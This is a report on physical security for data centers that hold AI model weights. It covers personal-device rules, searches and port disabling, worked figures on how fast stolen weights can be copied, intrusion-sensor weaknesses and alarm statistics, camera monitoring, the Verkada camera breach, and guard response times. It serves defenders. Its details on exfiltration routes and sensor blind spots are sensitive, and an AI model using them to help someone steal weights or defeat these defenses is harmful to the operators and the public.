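Sites can also reduce entries by using "remote hands", a service in which on-site staff do physical work on instructions from an engineer elsewhere. In an ordinary colocation facility, this usually gives the landlord's technicians access to the customer's machines. A high-security site can instead use two of its own cleared staff and keep the vendor's engineer outside, which removes the need for an escort. The two must understand the work well enough to refuse a harmful instruction.

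Some faults can't wait for the daily round, such as a coolant leak or a failed network switch that cuts off much of the hall. The operator therefore still needs a cleared pair on call at night, but the pair can do other work or rest in a nearby building until something breaks.

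## Phones, cameras and storage devices carried in and out

A cleared technician can take a phone, a watch or a memory card through every door that their badge opens. An escort watching the technician work can't see what is in their pockets. Operators therefore need rules about what people may carry in and out as well as who may enter, and they need machines that smuggled devices can't connect to.

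### What a carried object can do

A device carried into a data center can store data, record what people in the room see or say, transmit data to someone outside, or load harmful software onto a machine. A phone can do all four. A memory card has no camera or radio, but it can be used to take data out and bring harmful software in.

These uses involve very different amounts of data. A copy of a large model takes up hundreds of gigabytes, whereas a 256-bit encryption key, written as 64 characters, fits in one photograph. Harmful software can also be small. RAND cites a news report about Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. According to that report, the attackers set up several front companies to get one mechanic with a USB device into the plant. Stuxnet was only about half a megabyte, so a limit on how much data people could carry in would not have stopped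 it.

Some devices can interact with other systems without a cable. The Director of National Intelligence's 2005 guidance, *Portable Electronic Devices in Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, warns that portable devices can often interact "electrically or optically" with other systems in the room.

### How long it takes to copy a model

A model's size in bytes is its number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. A model with one trillion weights at 4 bits each is therefore 500 GB. Shops have sold fingertip-sized memory cards with twice that capacity since 2019. Copying 500 GB at 100 MB per second takes about 83 minutes.

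| Copy of a model with one trillion weights | Size | Time at 100 MB/s | Time at 1 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, 16 bits each | 2 TB | 5.6 hours | 33 minutes |
| All weights, 8 bits each | 1 TB | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |
| All weights, 4 bits each | 500 GB | 83 minutes | 8 minutes |
| A quarter of the weights, 4 bits each | 125 GB | 21 minutes | 2 minutes |

RAND advises defenders to assume 4 bits per weight even if the developer stores more, because models compressed that far still perform decently. But compressing the weights requires running software on them, so a thief who can only copy files has to take them at the size the developer uses.

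IAPS argues that the size of model weights protects them, which is true when a thief can only get them out slowly. A photograph of a screen showing 5,000 characters of code captures about 2,500 bytes, so 500 GB would take 200 million photographs, or more than six years at one per second. A phone uploading 10 MB per second would take 14 hours, but a shielded room blocks the signal it needs.

The large size of model weights offers much less protection against someone copying them to a storage device through a fast port, because a memory card is no bigger when it is full. That person still needs weights they can read, a working port and enough time to copy them.

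The time needed to copy model weights helps guards stop outsiders. In the worked example of the hypothetical data center, the intruder spends three minutes at the cage and rack, and the guards need five minutes to arrive. Copying the weights there would take another 83 minutes, so the guards would arrive in time even if the first alarm came at the cage. An insider on an ordinary shift sets off no alarm and may have hours to copy the weights. Either can avoid the copying time by pulling out an unencrypted drive.

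### Lockers, bans and issued tools

The simplest control is a row of lockers outside the door. Lockers keep out the phones of honest people, including phones hacked without their owners' knowledge, but they don't stop someone from carrying in a second phone in a pocket. The Department of Defense manual for special access programs lets security officers allow device storage areas inside a facility, but the devices must be off and stored where people don't discuss secrets.

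A ban has to define what it covers. Sheppard Air Force Base's *Attention Classified Work in Progress* (2026), a sign for areas where classified work is under way, prohibits all two-way devices and anything that can take photographs or record sound, such as phones, tablets, earbuds and "Google glasses". Sandia allows radios and music players only if they cannot record information or transmit data. Rules like these cover new products without naming them, but a guard can't always tell what a device can do. A data hall would also have to ban plain storage devices explicitly. A short list of approved models is easier to enforce, because the guard can refuse everything else.

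Microsoft forbids visitors to use personal phones and laptops, except to make emergency calls and take notes, but allows the devices in its colocation areas. Visitors may not take photos or plug a phone into a device. Where phones are allowed, an escort has to notice misuse as it happens. RAND's stricter SL4 measures ban phones, laptops and USB sticks inside or near the protected machines, with exceptions possible for employees but never for guests.

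Technicians still need laptops, test instruments and sometimes drives. If the operator issues these and keeps them inside, nobody has a good reason to bring their own. An issued laptop can also store stolen data, so staff have to count the equipment and prevent anyone from taking it out.

The issued tools also have to be good enough for the job. Homeland Security's inspector general found that Secret Service staff used personal phones for official work because their issued phones lacked capabilities they needed, according to ClearanceJobs. The staff were mostly on field operations, not in classified rooms, but technicians may also turn to personal devices if the official laptop can't run the right diagnostic program.

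Someone must also check who needs an issued device. DoD OIG's *Audit of Cybersecurity of DoD Classified Mobile Devices* (2024) examined phones and similar devices that the Pentagon issues for classified work. According to Biometric Update's *Classified DOD mobile devices found to have significant security holes*, some offices accepted "COVID-19" as the only justification for a device, and some had not made sure that every user had signed an up-to-date agreement.

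### Searches on the way in and out

Like Microsoft, Google Cloud uses metal detectors, and it combines them with video surveillance to stop equipment from leaving the floor without authorization. These checks are well suited to catching servers, metal-cased drives and phones.

Metal detectors are much less reliable for a memory card, which is mostly plastic and silicon and weighs less than half a gram. Neither company's description gives the smallest object its detectors can find. The US National Institute of Justice's 2003 standard for walk-through detectors has a class of small test objects that includes a screwdriver bit and a .22-caliber cartridge. Each contains a few grams of metal, so passing that test does not show that a detector can find a card. An operator can raise the sensitivity, but belt buckles and zippers will then keep setting off alarms unless staff change into metal-free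 clothing.

X-ray machines can reveal a device hidden in a bag or toolbox, but the operator has to recognize it, which is difficult when the toolbox is full of circuit boards. Screening works better when people carry less, which is another reason to keep tools inside the facility.

The 2020 edition of the Department of Defense manual requires procedures for inspecting belongings and vehicles on entry and exit, and advises having a lawyer review any procedure for inspecting people. It does not specify how often guards must search or how small an object they must be able to find.

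Random searches are effective mainly against people who carry things out repeatedly. If guards search one person in ten and never miss anything, they have a 65% chance of catching someone who makes ten trips (1 − 0.9^10), but only a 10% chance of catching someone who makes one. A thief with a large enough memory card needs only one trip, so guards at a room that holds model weights should search everyone.

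### Ports, tags, radio detectors and sweeps

Disabling ports protects against small memory cards that a search misses. RAND's SL3 measures use software to block unapproved devices from USB ports. At SL4 the operator removes the ports or fills them with epoxy, and at SL5 it cannot rely on software settings. Disabling ports does not stop someone from opening a server and taking out its drive. Technicians also usually need at least one working connection for repairs, which the operator can put behind a locked cover, logging each time someone opens it.

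Google tracks drives by their tags, which reveals when one is missing but not when someone has copied one and put it back. ServeTheHome describes a two-way locker at a Google site through which staff pass old drives into the destruction room, so that only people authorized to work there can reach them.

Tracking also has to continue after a drive stops being useful. SecurityWeek's *FBI Fails to Secure Sensitive Storage Media Destined for Destruction, Audit Reveals* reports that the Justice Department's inspector general found the FBI had not properly labeled or secured old storage devices that held sensitive information. Some sat on pallets for a long time without proper guarding.

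Radio detectors can find phones, watches and earbuds that are transmitting. GCSB recommends that New Zealand agencies use technical measures to detect active radio devices in secure areas and respond to them. Radio detectors miss phones that are switched off and anything without a radio, such as a memory card. They should work best in the Red Zones that Thiergart and colleagues propose, because the shielding and the ban on wireless devices leave few legitimate signals there.

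In a device sweep, trained staff search a room for objects that someone has left behind, so a sweep cannot find a device that has already been carried out. Staff search by eye and with radio receivers and instruments that react to electronic components even when the power is off. These instruments are useful in a meeting room or an empty anteroom, but among racks they react to the installed equipment too, so staff there have to compare each machine with a photograph or parts list of its approved state. RAND's levels call for monthly or weekly checks, while the Department of Defense manual leaves these examinations to the official who accredits the facility.

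### RAND's isolated room

At SL3, RAND wants even authorized staff to work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. For research that needs more freedom, one of RAND's alternatives is an isolated room where up to 50 people may run any code and extract unlimited output. The room's computers have no network connection to the outside and no working USB or Bluetooth, and no storage or other electronics may enter or leave.

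RAND calls this approach promising for the most flexible work, but more expensive and harder to scale. The approach relies on the assumption that people cannot carry much out in their heads or on paper. This is a safe assumption for weights, since 500 GB would fill more than 300 million pages at 1,500 bytes (3,000 characters of code) per page. It is less safe for research ideas, which may fit on a single page.

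Another of RAND's alternatives lets researchers run their own code on a server that limits its output, with a quota of perhaps 1 GB a month each. One dishonest researcher would need almost 42 years to take out 500 GB this way, and 50 working together would need ten months. In the isolated room, someone who got a single memory card past the guards and found a working port could copy the whole model onto it. RAND also warns that keeping all digital technology out of the room may become harder. Operators should therefore assume that searches will sometimes fail, and disable the ports.

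| | Microsoft's *Azure layered approach to physical security* | Department of Defense manual | RAND's isolated room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal electronics | Approved devices only | Only simple devices without loadable storage, apart from exceptions | None |
| Search | Full-body metal screening in and out | Belongings and vehicles, in and out | Method left to the operator |
| Exceptions | Not described | Medical needs, essential work devices, written waivers | Not described |

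At SL5, RAND adds limits on what may leave an isolated network. Several people must approve each removal, and the data must be encrypted on a device with at most a hundredth of the capacity needed for the full weights. For a 500 GB model, that is 5 GB, or about the capacity of one DVD. Guards are also more likely to notice a 12-centimeter disc than a memory card. The total may not exceed 50 GB a month, but a model of this size would need a lower limit, because ten months of removals at that rate would equal the full weights.

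The SL5 draft requires encrypted physical media for any transfer between two Weight Enclaves that exceeds the network limit. An authorized courier may therefore walk out with a complete model, and guards have no scanner that can show whether the drive's contents match the paperwork. The operator can have two people prepare and seal the drive, give the guards its serial number, and send the encryption key by another route.

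### Medical devices, smart glasses, laptops and spare parts

The Department of Defense manual exempts devices needed for a disability or for health, such as hearing aids, pacemakers and motorized wheelchairs. The security officer sets up a procedure for reporting them, and devices that can both send and receive signals need approval. Many hearing aids now fall into this group because they connect to phones.

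The operator should settle these cases before the person's first shift by checking the device's exact model and whether its radio can safely be turned off. The shielding and disabled ports then limit what the device could do. Paramedics' equipment is harder to control because the manual allows it in during an emergency, when nobody has time to inspect it.

Smart watches are easier to keep out than prescription smart glasses, since the operator can ban all watches and hang up clocks. These glasses have a camera, but the wearer needs them to see. An employee can keep an ordinary pair at work and change at the locker. The operator may have to pay for that pair, but this is much cheaper than checking every frame for a camera.

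A vendor's laptop can bring in harmful software and take out data. The safest solution is a laptop that belongs to the operator and never leaves the site. The vendor sends its diagnostic software ahead for staff to check. The SL5 draft already requires staff to hold outside data, including code that AI models may process, in a separate staging area until it passes screening. If the work requires the vendor's own machine, the Pentagon's waiver procedure is a useful model. It requires a written request that lists the safeguards and the remaining risks.

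Data centers have to let in replacement parts. Microsoft compares each delivered part with its work ticket, scans it into the inventory and inspects unscheduled deliveries before they reach a computer room. These checks catch a part that nobody ordered, but not a tampered part with the right serial number. Detecting tampering takes physical inspection and testing, which the SL5 draft also requires.

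Broken parts can carry data out of the site, because many contain memory and vendors often want them back under warranty. An operator that destroys every broken part with memory instead of returning it may have to pay for the part, but guards can then stop anything electronic at the exit unless it has a release order.

### When people broke the rules

In 2010, Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of classified and sensitive documents onto rewritable discs, at least one of which looked like a music CD. Colleagues were used to seeing music CDs in the secure room, and the computers could write to discs. The Pentagon later disabled writing to removable media on most computers on its secret network. In March 2011, officials told the Senate that about 12% of the network's computers could still write to removable media, for operational reasons.

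Los Alamos had a similar failure in 2006. Police on an unrelated call found classified material from the laboratory, including USB drives, at the home of a contractor's employee. The Department of Energy's inspector general found that the laboratory had left open some ports that people could use to move data off classified systems. The department later proposed $3.3 million in fines against the laboratory's former and current managers.

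In 2009, Kristian Saucier, a US Navy sailor, photographed restricted parts of a nuclear submarine with his phone. The Navy learned of the photos only after someone found the phone at a waste site in 2012. In 2016, a court sentenced him to a year in prison.

Guards at the door did not discover any of these three cases, which show how long a violation can go unnoticed. The cases don't prove that searches are useless, because successful searches seldom make the news.

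In a more recent case, an FBI employee alleged that radio readings showed phones in a secure area where they were banned, and that the area's chief security officer ordered him to stop looking (The Washington Times, 2022). The FBI referred the claim to internal reviewers and the Justice Department's inspector general, but a referral does not establish that the claim is true. If it is true, the radio detector worked, but nobody acted on the readings.

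Such cases come to light by chance, so an operator can't use them to estimate how often its own rules fail. For SL4, RAND recommends a more direct test, in which a team starts at the server that holds the weights and looks for ways to get information out. The operator then closes each route the team finds.

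## Cameras and intrusion sensors

Intrusion sensors can detect someone who bypasses badges, escorts and searches by climbing the fence, cutting through a wall or forcing a door while the hall is empty. They register a physical change, such as a shaking fence or a warm body crossing a room. Wind, rain and animals cause many of the same changes, so a person or a program has to look at video and decide what set off the alarm.

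### What each sensor registers

Nuclear sites also use most of the sensors a data center might buy. *Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems* (Bowen, Sohinki and Potter, 2017), a guide for NRC licensees, explains how these sensors work and what interferes with them. The table adds laser scanners, a newer type.

| Sensor | What it registers | Common nuisance alarms | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
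| Fence vibration | Movement or noise in the fence | Wind, hail, rattling signs | Loose fence fabric |
| Buried cable | A disturbed electromagnetic field between two cables | Flowing water, vehicles, groups of small animals | Buried metal, changes in soil moisture |
| Outdoor microwave | A change in the signal between a transmitter and a receiver | The start of hard rain, rippling puddles, rabbits | Uneven ground, wet heavy snow |
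| Infrared beams | A blocked beam of invisible light | Blowing debris, flocks of birds, thick fog | Snow covering the lowest beam |
| Laser scanner | A change in the distance to nearby surfaces, from reflected light | Heavy rain, dust, moving plants | Dense fog, a dirty lens |
| Balanced magnetic door switch | A change in a magnetic field as the door opens | Worn latches, misaligned doors | Reacts only to opening, not to a hole in the door |
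| Passive infrared room sensor | A temperature contrast that moves | Sunlight, heaters, insects on the sensor | Obstacles, a room near body temperature |
| Indoor microwave | A frequency shift in waves reflected from a moving object | Fans, water in plastic pipes, people behind thin walls | Metal cabinets |

A fence sensor usually raises an alarm only after several disturbances within a short time. Requiring more disturbances reduces nuisance alarms but makes the sensor more likely to miss a climber. Some models become less sensitive as the wind rises. Bowen and colleagues warn that these models may stop detecting intruders in a strong wind without the operator knowing. They would rather have the operator see the extra alarms and take other measures, such as posting a guard.

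Outdoor sensors can cover each other's weak spots. A buried cable detects crawling intruders well, but its field reaches only about a meter above the ground. A column of infrared beams can be much taller. Microwave sensors have dead spots close to their antennas, so installers overlap neighboring pairs by up to ten meters.

A balanced door switch has a second magnet, so holding a foreign magnet near it triggers an alarm, as opening the door does. Sites commonly require an alarm by the time the door's edge has moved 2.5 centimeters, but no alarm for movements of up to 1.2 centimeters, so that a little play in the latch doesn't set it off. Large roll-up doors, like those at many loading docks, are hard to keep aligned well enough to meet these limits.

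Even a perfect switch reacts only when the door opens, which is too late at the building door in the hypothetical data center example. A vibration sensor on the door can raise the alarm while the intruder is still breaking through.

### Motion sensors among the racks

Passive infrared sensors are the most common room sensors, but they are poorly suited to parts of a data hall. The aisle behind a row of air-cooled servers, where the fans blow out hot air, can be close to body temperature, which leaves little contrast between a person and the background. Racks also block the sensor's view. A microwave sensor doesn't depend on heat, but server fans can set it off. It can also react to people on the other side of a thin wall, where there may be another tenant's corridor in a colocation building.

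Infrared sensors best detect someone walking across their view, while microwave sensors best detect someone walking toward or away from them. An operator could therefore point a microwave sensor down each aisle and aim an infrared sensor across the entrance. Someone should walk every aisle to test the coverage, and repeat the test whenever racks are moved.

Room sensors are of little use while technicians are working, because the technicians set them off too. They are much more useful with the repair schedule described earlier, which leaves the hall empty for 16 hours a day.

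### What tests have measured

The NRC's goal for a perimeter is to detect a person who weighs at least 35 kilograms, whether they walk, run, crawl, jump or roll. The goal also allows at most one nuisance alarm and one false alarm per zone per day. A false alarm here means one caused by an equipment fault rather than by something harmless outside. These figures are design targets, not measured rates.

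Testers often simulate a crawling intruder by dragging a 30-centimeter aluminum sphere through the detection zone. *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm* (Russell, 2025) gives the sphere's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar, as 0.07 square meters, compared with about 0.1 for a person crawling on their belly. A radar that detects the sphere should also detect the person.

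Bowen and colleagues recommend 30 trials per zone without a miss, one more than the minimum for showing a 90% detection rate with 95% confidence. For room sensors, their guide accepts 29 detections out of 30 as showing the same, but that result supports only about 82% confidence. With one miss, the tester needs 46 trials to reach 95%.

*Fencing Intruders Out* (Madsen, 1988) reports about 400 test intrusions at Sandia, in which detection varied widely between combinations of fence and sensor. An operator therefore cannot infer a detection rate for its own fence from the sensor's brochure. Climbing the fences took only 3 to 20 seconds, though some were 12 feet high, so a fence is mainly useful for holding a sensor and marking the boundary.

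### Why nearly every alarm is harmless

Suppose a site has 200 sensors, each with a nuisance alarm once every 20 days on average, or 0.05 a day. That is far better than the NRC's goal, but it still adds up to 200 × 0.05 × 365 = 3,650 nuisance alarms a year, or ten a day. If there is one real intrusion a year and the sensors detect it with a probability of 0.9, the share of alarms that are real is:

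0.9 / (3,650 + 0.9) ≈ 0.025%

That is about one alarm in 4,000. An operator who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99.975% of the time but would miss every intrusion. Guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant had in fact become used to ignoring alarms before protesters broke in.

The alarms also come in bursts. Sandia National Laboratories (2023) recorded about 5,000 radar alarms at a traditional perimeter during one rainstorm. One person spending 30 seconds on each alarm would need almost 42 hours to check them all. The National Nuclear Security Administration therefore lists the nuisance alarm rate among the factors that determine the probability of detection.

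Staged intrusions can keep operators alert. Staging one a week would raise the share of alarms caused by a person to about one in 78. It would also show how often operators recognize an intruder, which sensor tests do not measure.

### What pairing sensors gains and loses

An operator can reduce nuisance alarms by placing two different sensors at each position and counting an alarm only if both react. If unrelated events set off the two sensors, each at a rate of r a day, the expected number of joint nuisance alarms a day is:

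2 × r² × w

Here w is the longest gap allowed between the two reactions, in days. The table shows the results for the same 200 positions, with a ten-second gap and a detection probability of 0.9 for each sensor.

| Arrangement | Probability of detection | Nuisance alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.90 | 3,650 | 0.025% |
| Two sensors, either raises an alarm | 0.99 | 7,300 | 0.014% |
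| Two sensors, both must react, unrelated causes | 0.81 | 0.04 | 95% |
| Two sensors, both must react, 1% of nuisance alarms share a cause | 0.81 | 37 | 2.2% |

Requiring both sensors to react makes an alarm much more likely to be real, but nearly doubles the chance of missing an intruder, from 10% to 19%. The gain also depends on the two sensors having different weaknesses. If even 1% of nuisance alarms come from something that affects both sensors, such as a storm or a large animal, almost all the nuisance alarms that remain will come from these shared causes.

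Commercial units that combine infrared and microwave sensors in one housing usually raise an alarm only if both sensors react, so an intruder who defeats either one defeats the unit. Bowen and colleagues calculate that two sensors with a detection probability of 0.95 each have a combined probability of only 0.90, which may be too low for some sites. The real figure can be lower because the sensors face the same way but are best at detecting movement in different directions. The guide therefore says that such a unit should never replace two separately installed sensors in high-security rooms.

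### Judging an alarm from video

When a sensor raises an alarm, the system should show the nearest camera's feed on the operator's screen. But Bowen and colleagues point out that the intruder may be out of view by the time the operator looks, so the system should also save images from the moment of the alarm and show those first.

An operator needs a more detailed image to recognize a person than to notice that something moved, and a still more detailed one to identify that person. Uneven lighting leaves dark patches where even a good camera shows little. Thermal cameras, which Google uses at its outer fence, work in complete darkness because they detect heat, but they are less useful for identifying faces.

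Slow assessment can cancel the benefit of early detection. In the worked example, an alarm at the building door leaves the guards 90 seconds more than they need. If the operator takes two minutes longer than planned to check the alarm, the guards arrive too late.

### How long people can watch a screen

Some sites have staff watch live video without waiting for an alarm. Bowen and colleagues consider even eight cameras very difficult for one operator to monitor, though they cite no experiment. In the UK Home Office study *CCTV: Making It Work*, Wallace and Diffley (1998) asked people to spot a target on one or more screens. Participants spotted about 85% of targets with one screen, 74% with four, 58% with six and 53% with nine.

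Attention also declines over time. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial in small steps and report occasional double steps. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and 26% to 28% in each of the next three half hours, so most of the decline came early.

Security companies often claim that camera operators' attention collapses after about 20 minutes. A likely origin is Green's *The Appropriate and Effective Use of Security Technologies in U.S. Schools* (1999), a Sandia guide. It refers to experiments at Sandia about 20 years earlier and says that most people's attention fell "well below acceptable levels" after 20 minutes of watching monitors, but gives no detection rates. A more dramatic version, that operators miss 95% of activity after 22 minutes, usually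 traces back to a 2002 article in the trade magazine *Security Oz*, not to a published experiment.

The evidence is good enough to rule out live viewing as a site's main means of detection, although Mackworth tested people watching a dial rather than security video, and an operator watching a busy street may stay alert longer than one watching an empty fence. Operators who look at video only when a sensor reacts don't have to stare at an unchanging picture for hours.

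### Software that assesses the picture

Video motion detection raises an alarm when part of the picture changes. Early versions reacted to almost anything, including insects walking across the camera's cover. Newer software is designed to classify what moved and follow its path. Video motion detection works best indoors, where there is no rain, snow or fog. Bowen and colleagues recommend using it together with other sensors.

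T&D World's *Intrusion Detection System Uses Radar and Sensing* describes a trial in which software reduced 77,000 sensor signals to 973 alerts and, according to the two companies selling the system, eliminated false alarms. That claim does not establish how many intruders the software would miss.

Sandia National Laboratories has published more detailed tests, but it helped develop the systems it tested. One was ReKon, a portable perimeter security system whose prototype, according to Sandia, combined infrared, fence and ground sensors with video motion detection. Sandia (2017) reported that machine learning cut ReKon's nuisance alarms from 8.86 a day to 0.02, or about one every 50 days.

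A newer program, Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA), looks for movement toward something, such as an intruder's approach, rather than back-and-forth movement, such as a swaying branch. It can combine radar, laser scanners, video, sonar and radio receivers, according to *Topical Report for DMA* (Horowitz, 2026). Depending on the case, it raises an alarm from a single sensor or requires several to agree, which avoids some of the detection losses of a fixed pair of sensors.

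*Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors* (Russell, 2026) reports that the program detected all 35 test intruders in each of four groups: people walking, running, crawling on hands and knees, and crawling on their bellies. This demonstrates a detection rate of at least 92% for each group, at 95% confidence. The evidence on nuisance alarms is weaker because Sandia collected them for only 28 hours. Even with no nuisance alarms in that time, the true rate could be as high as 2.6 a day, and the test did not cover a full year's weather.

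Sandia also flew drones past three radars on 95 flights, then combined each radar's data with that of a passive radio detector:

| Radar | Nuisance alarms a day, alone | Nuisance alarms a day, combined | Detection rate, alone | Detection rate, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magos | 60 | 2 | 23% | 42% |
| EchoGuard | 509 | 4 | 54% | 67% |
| EchoShield | 33 | 2 | 80% | 88% |

Both measures improved, but the best combination still missed about one drone in eight.

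After discussing the results with Sandia in July 2024, the NRC asked for an assessment of the program's vulnerabilities. Sandia planned to have several agencies try to cross a detection zone unnoticed, and to finish in June 2026. This test is harder than the earlier ones because the testers look for weaknesses instead of following set routes, but it does not cover hacking. In September 2025 most of the code was still in development, and Russell considered it not ready for a cyber assessment. An operator that relies on such a program for every alarm would need a backup, since one software fault could affect the whole perimeter.

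### Blind spots, dead cameras and short recordings

Cameras and sensors can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a site has 1,000 cameras and each fails once every five years on average. If staff find failures only at a monthly check, about eight cameras are dead at any time. With weekly checks, about two are. Software that immediately reports a lost signal shortens the delay further, but it may miss a camera that has a dirty lens or that someone has turned to face a wall.

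Bowen and colleagues recommend a simple test of every sensor each week and a full performance test every six months. They also call for tamper alarms on all components, at least eight hours of backup power, and line supervision for the cables between the sensors and the alarm station. New cabinets or partitions can create a blind spot without damaging anything, so staff should retest the sensors after a change to the room.

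The LANL engineering standards require performance testing before the laboratory certifies a security system. For the most dangerous nuclear material, they also require two separate communication routes to the alarm computers, so a single cut cable does not silence the alarms. Both routes must run in conduits encased in red concrete.

Short retention can leave a site without the footage it needs even if the cameras worked perfectly. A large site can afford to keep footage longer than Microsoft's minimum of 90 days. A thousand cameras recording at 4 megabits per second produce 43 terabytes a day, or about 16 petabytes a year. At an assumed $30 per terabyte, the drives for a full year of footage cost around $470,000, before backups. An operator could save money by keeping only the footage from the data hall and its entrances for the full year.

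### The Verkada breach

Cameras can also give outsiders a view into a building. In March 2021, an intruder gained access to more than 150,000 cameras belonging to customers of Verkada, a California company whose cameras store video in the cloud. The fullest account is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024). Verkada settled the case but rejected the complaint's allegations, according to California Insider's *Security camera company to pay $2.95 million settlement with FTC*.

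The complaint describes an earlier break-in. In December 2020, an employee failed to restore the security settings on an old server that Verkada used to build camera software. An intruder installed Mirai, a malicious program, and used the server to attack other targets on the internet. Verkada learned of this more than two weeks later, when Amazon's cloud security team flagged the activity. The server kept such poor logs that investigators could not tell whether the intruder had taken data.

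The investigators recommended stronger logins, an end to shared accounts and better alerts. In February 2021, a second firm reported critical gaps in areas such as administrator privileges and monitoring. According to the complaint, Verkada did not close the known gaps in time.

On March 8, another intruder exploited a flaw in Verkada's customer support server that, according to the complaint, resulted from missing precautions during a scheduled update. The intruder took over a support account with "Super Admin" privileges, which allowed remote viewing of customers' cameras so that Verkada's staff could provide technical help.

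The intruder watched patients in psychiatric hospitals, children playing in a room and prisoners in their cells. Tesla was another affected customer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Verkada Settles FTC Probe of Hack Exposing Tesla, Hospitals* (2024). After several hours, the intruder told the news media, and Verkada learned of the breach only when a journalist asked for comment.

Verkada's investigation found that the intruder had accessed thousands of cameras and watched some for more than an hour. The intruder also took several gigabytes of data, including floor plans, scrambled passwords and Wi-Fi credentials, and ran commands on customers' cameras. Verkada said the breach affected only 97 of its 6,000 customers, according to Beyond Identity's *Verkada to pay $2.95 million over FTC probe into security camera hacking*. This doesn't necessarily contradict the larger figures, since one customer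 may have hundreds of cameras and the 150,000 includes cameras the intruder could have viewed but didn't.

In announcing its case against Verkada, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, listed basic security failings such as not requiring unique and complex passwords. The $2.95 million penalty, however, was for unlawful marketing emails. The settlement addresses the security failings by requiring better practices, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *FTC fines Verkada for $2.9M for violating CAN-SPAM Act*.

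At an AI data center, a similar breach could reveal when guards make their rounds, which racks technicians visit and what they type. A camera that accepts commands from an intruder could also give the intruder access to other machines on the same network. Putting the cameras on a separate network would limit that access, but the intruder could still watch through them. To prevent this, the operator has to control the accounts and encryption keys itself and give the vendor's support staff access only for a specific repair.

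Cloud management is useful to a small business, which may have nobody to install updates or notice a dead camera. A data center needs it less because it has its own technicians and servers and can keep the whole system on site. Bowen and colleagues advise nuclear sites that nobody should be able to change the status of an intrusion detection system from outside the protected area. A vendor account that can switch off alarms from anywhere on the internet would break that rule.

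## Guard forces and response times

An alarm protects the servers only if someone arrives who can stop the intruder. Many data centers hire a guard company whose staff watch, report and call the police. Some operators employ their own guards, who may carry guns, while US nuclear sites have forces trained to fight off an attack. These forces differ in how quickly they arrive and how likely they are to win, and both factors go into calculating how well a site is protected.

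### Three kinds of guard force

| | Contract guards | In-house or armed corporate guards | Nuclear protective forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Check visitors, patrol, report | The same, plus confronting intruders if the employer wants it | Stop an armed attack |
| Arms | Usually none | None, or a handgun | Rifles; machine guns and armored vehicles at some sites |
| Power to use force | Mostly the same as any citizen's | The same, with arrest powers in some states | State law at power plants, federal law at Department of Energy sites |
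| Training | Often a few days or less | Set by the employer, plus any state firearms course | Yearly weapons tests, regular drills, mock attacks |
| Vetting | Usually a criminal record check | Set by the employer | FBI check, psychological assessment and drug tests; clearances at Energy sites |
| Response | Observe, then wait for police | Depends on staffing and orders | Armed responders already on site |

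State training requirements for contract guards vary widely. California requires 40 hours, only eight of them before the first shift, and some states require none for unarmed guards. An operator can ask for more in its contract.

A private guard generally has the same right to use force as anyone else defending themselves or their property. In most states, this means deadly force is lawful only to prevent death, serious injury or certain violent crimes, so a guard may not shoot a fleeing thief to recover a stolen hard drive. Texas also allows deadly force against some burglaries and nighttime thefts if the owner has no other safe way to protect the property. Virginia lets registered armed guards make arrests for offenses they witness on the premises they protect. A company with data centers in several states therefore needs different guard orders for each state.

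Guards at commercial nuclear power plants are also private employees, but the NRC regulates them closely. Each large plant must keep at least ten armed responders inside its protected area at all times, with no other duties that could interfere with their response. They may use deadly force to defend themselves or others, or where state or federal law otherwise allows it. Each responder takes part in a tactical drill every quarter and a mock attack every year.

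The Department of Energy's protective forces guard nuclear weapons plants and laboratories. Most of the guards work for contractors, but federal law lets them carry firearms and make arrests. Many hold a high-level clearance and have yearly medical and psychological reviews. The strictest fitness standard, for guards who may have to recapture a building, includes running a mile in eight and a half minutes.

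Warning signs about deadly force at Los Alamos National Laboratory cite 10 CFR 1047.7, a federal regulation that allows deadly force to defend life, to protect nuclear weapons and larger quantities of nuclear material, and in some cases to catch people who commit offenses against any of these. The regulation does not list secret information or model weights. An AI company could hire former guards from nuclear sites and buy the same rifles, but its guards would not have the same right to use them.

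### How quickly guards must arrive

The SL5 draft adopts two response limits from the SCIF rules. According to Thiergart and colleagues, guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes for open storage, where secret material is left accessible outside containers, and within 15 minutes for closed storage, where staff lock everything in government-approved containers before leaving the room.

These definitions suit papers and safes better than running servers. Staff can put a document away at night, but a model in use stays unencrypted in the accelerators' memory. Server racks are also much weaker than approved containers such as the common Class 5 safe, which must withstand ten minutes of forced attack. Many rack doors would fail far sooner. The draft requires shielded racks for Weight Enclaves, but shielding that blocks radio signals does not make a rack resistant to forced entry.

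It is safer to treat a running data hall as open storage and apply the 5-minute limit, because an intruder may also want to plant a device, which is possible without reading anything. The case for a longer limit is that a chip's memory is harder to read than a page and that cutting the power erases most of it. Hardware that keeps the weights encrypted outside the processor would strengthen that case. Backup drives in an approved safe could qualify for 15 minutes.

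Guards can meet the limit and still arrive too late. In the hypothetical data center they take exactly five minutes, which is too long if the first alarm comes at the hall door. If they took 15 minutes, even a perfect sensor on the fence would not help them stop an intruder who pulls out a drive, because he needs only seven minutes to reach the rack and finish. They might still stop someone who has to copy a whole model through a port.

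A response-time limit also has to specify who must arrive. One unarmed guard who reaches the door in four minutes may meet the limit but be unable to stop an intruder. A better test measures the time until enough guards are in position, and is run at night and in bad weather as well as in easy conditions.

### Waiting for the police

Observe-and-report guards usually rely on the local police to stop an intruder. *False Burglar Alarms*, a US Justice Department guide, estimates that 94% to 98% of burglar alarm calls to police are false. In 2000, Salt Lake City stopped sending officers to most burglar alarms unless someone on the scene had confirmed a problem, and its alarm dispatches fell by about 90%.

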